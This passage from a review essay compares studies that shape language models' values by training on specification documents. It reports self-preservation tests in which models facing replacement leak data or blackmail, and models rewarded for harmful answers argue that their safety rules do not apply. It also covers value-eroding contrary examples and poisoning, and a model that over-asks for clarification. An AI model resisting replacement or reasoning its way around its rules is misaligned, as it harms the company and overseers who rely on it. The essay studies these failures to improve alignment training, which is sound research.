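Li and colleagues also tested whether documents can improve a model's behaviour when the stakes are higher. The test put a model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by causing harm, for example by leaking company data. The researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. They trained models first on documents about this specification, then on short conversations in which an assistant follows it and writes out its reasoning.

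Baines and colleagues measured the published models again. The table gives both teams' figures for how often each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

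The large effect on Qwen2.5 holds up well. When Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, they measured 44% misalignment with conversations alone and 6% with documents first, though they reused the original team's document-trained parameters. For Qwen3, the conversations alone removed most of the misalignment, and by Baines and colleagues' figures the documents reduced it by only three more percentage points.

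### What 41 million tokens of documents buy

Training on documents first reduced the number of conversations needed to reach the same results. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations with the documents than without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations contained no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer if they did. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. These runs used a single seed.

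The saving looks smaller in tokens. At the top of the range, a 40-fold reduction means 2,000 conversations instead of 80,000. The documents contain 41 million tokens, or about 525 for each of the 78,000 conversations saved. A conversation with written reasoning could easily be that long, so the total number of tokens might stay about the same. A tenfold reduction could also mean 1,250 conversations instead of 12,500. In that case, the documents would use about 3,600 tokens for each conversation saved, probably more than the conversation itself. The stronger argument for the documents is that models trained on both documents and conversations did better than models trained on conversations alone at nearly every size.

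Whether the total of 41 million tokens is small depends on the comparison. It is about 0.0007% of the text used to pretrain Olmo 3, but about 100 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that taught models to write gibberish. It would make about 41,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, roughly the average length in a similar corpus that Baines and colleagues built. But the teacher wrote only one specification, and a language model generated all the documents by elaborating on it, so the set contains very few distinct ideas.

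### How much one instruction is worth

The specification works through language, which classical teaching theory leaves out. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) measured how many examples a statement can replace. They invented short arithmetic programs and trained Qwen3-14B on either a program's source code or worked examples of it. One copy of the code, seen once in each of five training passes, taught the model to carry out the program about as well as up to 100 worked examples did.

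Training on the code alone achieved almost nothing unless the model had first trained on 100 other programs, each with its code and 30 worked examples, to learn how a program's text relates to its behaviour. If this preparation saves 99 examples on each later program, the savings match the 3,000 examples it used after about 30 programs. Even with the preparation, the model's average accuracy was only 37%, and it did better with the code in its prompt.

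The tasks were programs and artificial grammars, so the figure of 100 does not carry over to values, but the need for preparation might. Conversations that show an assistant acting on its specification could provide that preparation, which would help explain why documents and conversations worked so much better together on Qwen2.5. For common values, pretraining may already have provided some of it, because people often state a principle and act on it in the same text. Attackers benefit from the same ability to act on a stated rule when their documents state the rule instead of demonstrating it.

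Cook and colleagues also found that stating a rule can correct for lopsided examples. They trained GPT-4o on examples of invented ciphers, but most of the examples shifted letters by one of a few amounts, and the model did worse on other shifts. Training it on the ciphers' code as well gave the best results of any method they tried. The code covered every shift, and the examples showed the model how to apply it.

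### Training from one principle

In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace human feedback in training. These principles can be very short. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used only one, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and the largest dialogue models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

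A single principle still produced many training examples, because the judging model applied it to many answers and the learner trained on those judgments. The principle could be short because the judge had already learned a notion of what is good for humanity. The designer therefore needs fewer examples, but leaves the details of the target to the judge's prior. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) repeats a warning from Kundu and colleagues that the model fills in the meaning of such a principle from its earlier training data. It may then favour whichever views are best represented there, in ways that are hard to notice before release.

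A more recent approach rewards the desired character in many concrete situations. OpenAI researchers trained models this way in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), using realistic scenarios chosen to bring out beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in domains absent from training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is again a developer's study of its own methods.

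### A few contrary examples

A value is of limited use to a designer if a few contrary examples can erase it. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which an AI clerk chooses crews for trading ships. They trained some copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents in which such clerks follow a charter of fair allocation, and other copies on documents in which the clerks minimise cost. Each copy went through its set of about 47.5 million tokens four times. All the copies then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

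When the charter and cost later pointed to different crews, the models followed their documents, with the charter model choosing the charter's crew 90% of the time and the cost model choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before.

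The result is less surprising than the figure of 2% makes it look, because the other 8,028 decisions fit both motives equally well. All the evidence about which motive is right came from the 164 contrary examples. If we treat 90% and 13% as the learner's confidence in the charter, its log-odds fell by 4.1 nats, or only 0.025 nats per contrary example. A designer could presumably counter this by including decisions that favour the charter. Baines and colleagues tried a set with 10% of each kind, and it weakened both motives, as we would expect if examples on both sides pull the learner away from its prior.

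Conversations that contradicted the specification also undid the Qwen models' training. When about 200 of the roughly 10,000 conversations were contrary, misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. When 20% were contrary, misalignment with the documents was back at the original model's level, although still lower than with conversations alone. Qwen3's misalignment did not return to its original level until 80% of the conversations were contrary. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but that curve starts at about 50% misalignment with no contrary data, which does not match the 5% they reported elsewhere.

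### Rules that no example shows

Documents are most useful to a designer if they can cover situations that the examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models only on decisions that depended on five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions, so the models had learned partly from examples in the documents and not only from the stated rules.

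Fine-tuning on some rules can even weaken others. In a second invented setting, the researchers trained models on documents about a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules. GLM-4.5-Air then applied four of these rules in 75% of tests. After further training on about 1,000 examples, most of them programs that used only the other four rules, the rate fell to 50%. The model may have treated the examples as representative, so that a rule's absence from so many programs counted as evidence against it.

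### Other developers' attempts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing fictional AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

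On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, both kinds of document did at least as well as no documents, and on one benchmark the documents about bad behaviour gave the better score. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. One explanation the researchers offer is that both kinds of document draw the model's attention to alignment, whatever the AI in the story does.

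Differences in the documents and in later training may explain why this result seems to contradict the drop in blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues got from a similar number of tokens. Anthropic's documents described a named character and the principles behind its behaviour, while OpenAI's showed various AIs making a choice. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, so its models had no examples of good conduct to interpret in light of the documents. Li and colleagues found that their documents had far less effect without such examples.

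Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that sample conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, and that synthetic documents improved it on most of them. Before that, the team had spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, which often damaged the model's general abilities. The early models could list the intended traits but did not reliably act on them, so testing only their knowledge would have made the training look successful too soon.

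One of the team's failures shows what happens when a teaching set lacks negative examples. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the researchers wrote conversations that demonstrated this behavior. Each was reasonable by itself, but the model began to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example paired an unclear request with a clarifying question, so always asking fitted the data as well as asking only when necessary. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this kind, much as clean examples confine a backdoor to its trigger.

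### Explanations compared with more rules

If reasons rule out rival interpretations, a specification that explains its rules should teach better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into many subrules and was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

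Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A subrule works like an extra labelled case and settles only the cases it covers, while a model can also use an explanation to decide cases that nobody listed.

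A later experiment found no such advantage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b separately on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second said they apply because the constitution assigns them, and the third derived four of them from the remaining one, a rule to favour America. The second and third models could cite their reasons when asked to explain a choice. Yet on the agentic misalignment test, the third model took harmful actions about as often as the original model, and the other two did so slightly more often.

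The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. All three ended up about equally harmful. Most of their harmful answers came after an argument that their rules did not apply, and such arguments were about as common for the model with value-based reasons as for the others. One model's output noted that a crime was not violent, implying that the rule against harm did not cover it.

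Li and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons on models that no one had rewarded for breaking the rules, whereas Khursheed and colleagues steadily rewarded theirs for breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed small differences. Their reason for avoiding harm, that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, does little to help a model tell which requests are harmful. A reason can replace examples only if it helps the model decide cases that the examples leave out. To test this, researchers could give models the same rules with different explanations, some that settle disputed cases and others that merely endorse the rules, and compare how the models handle those cases.
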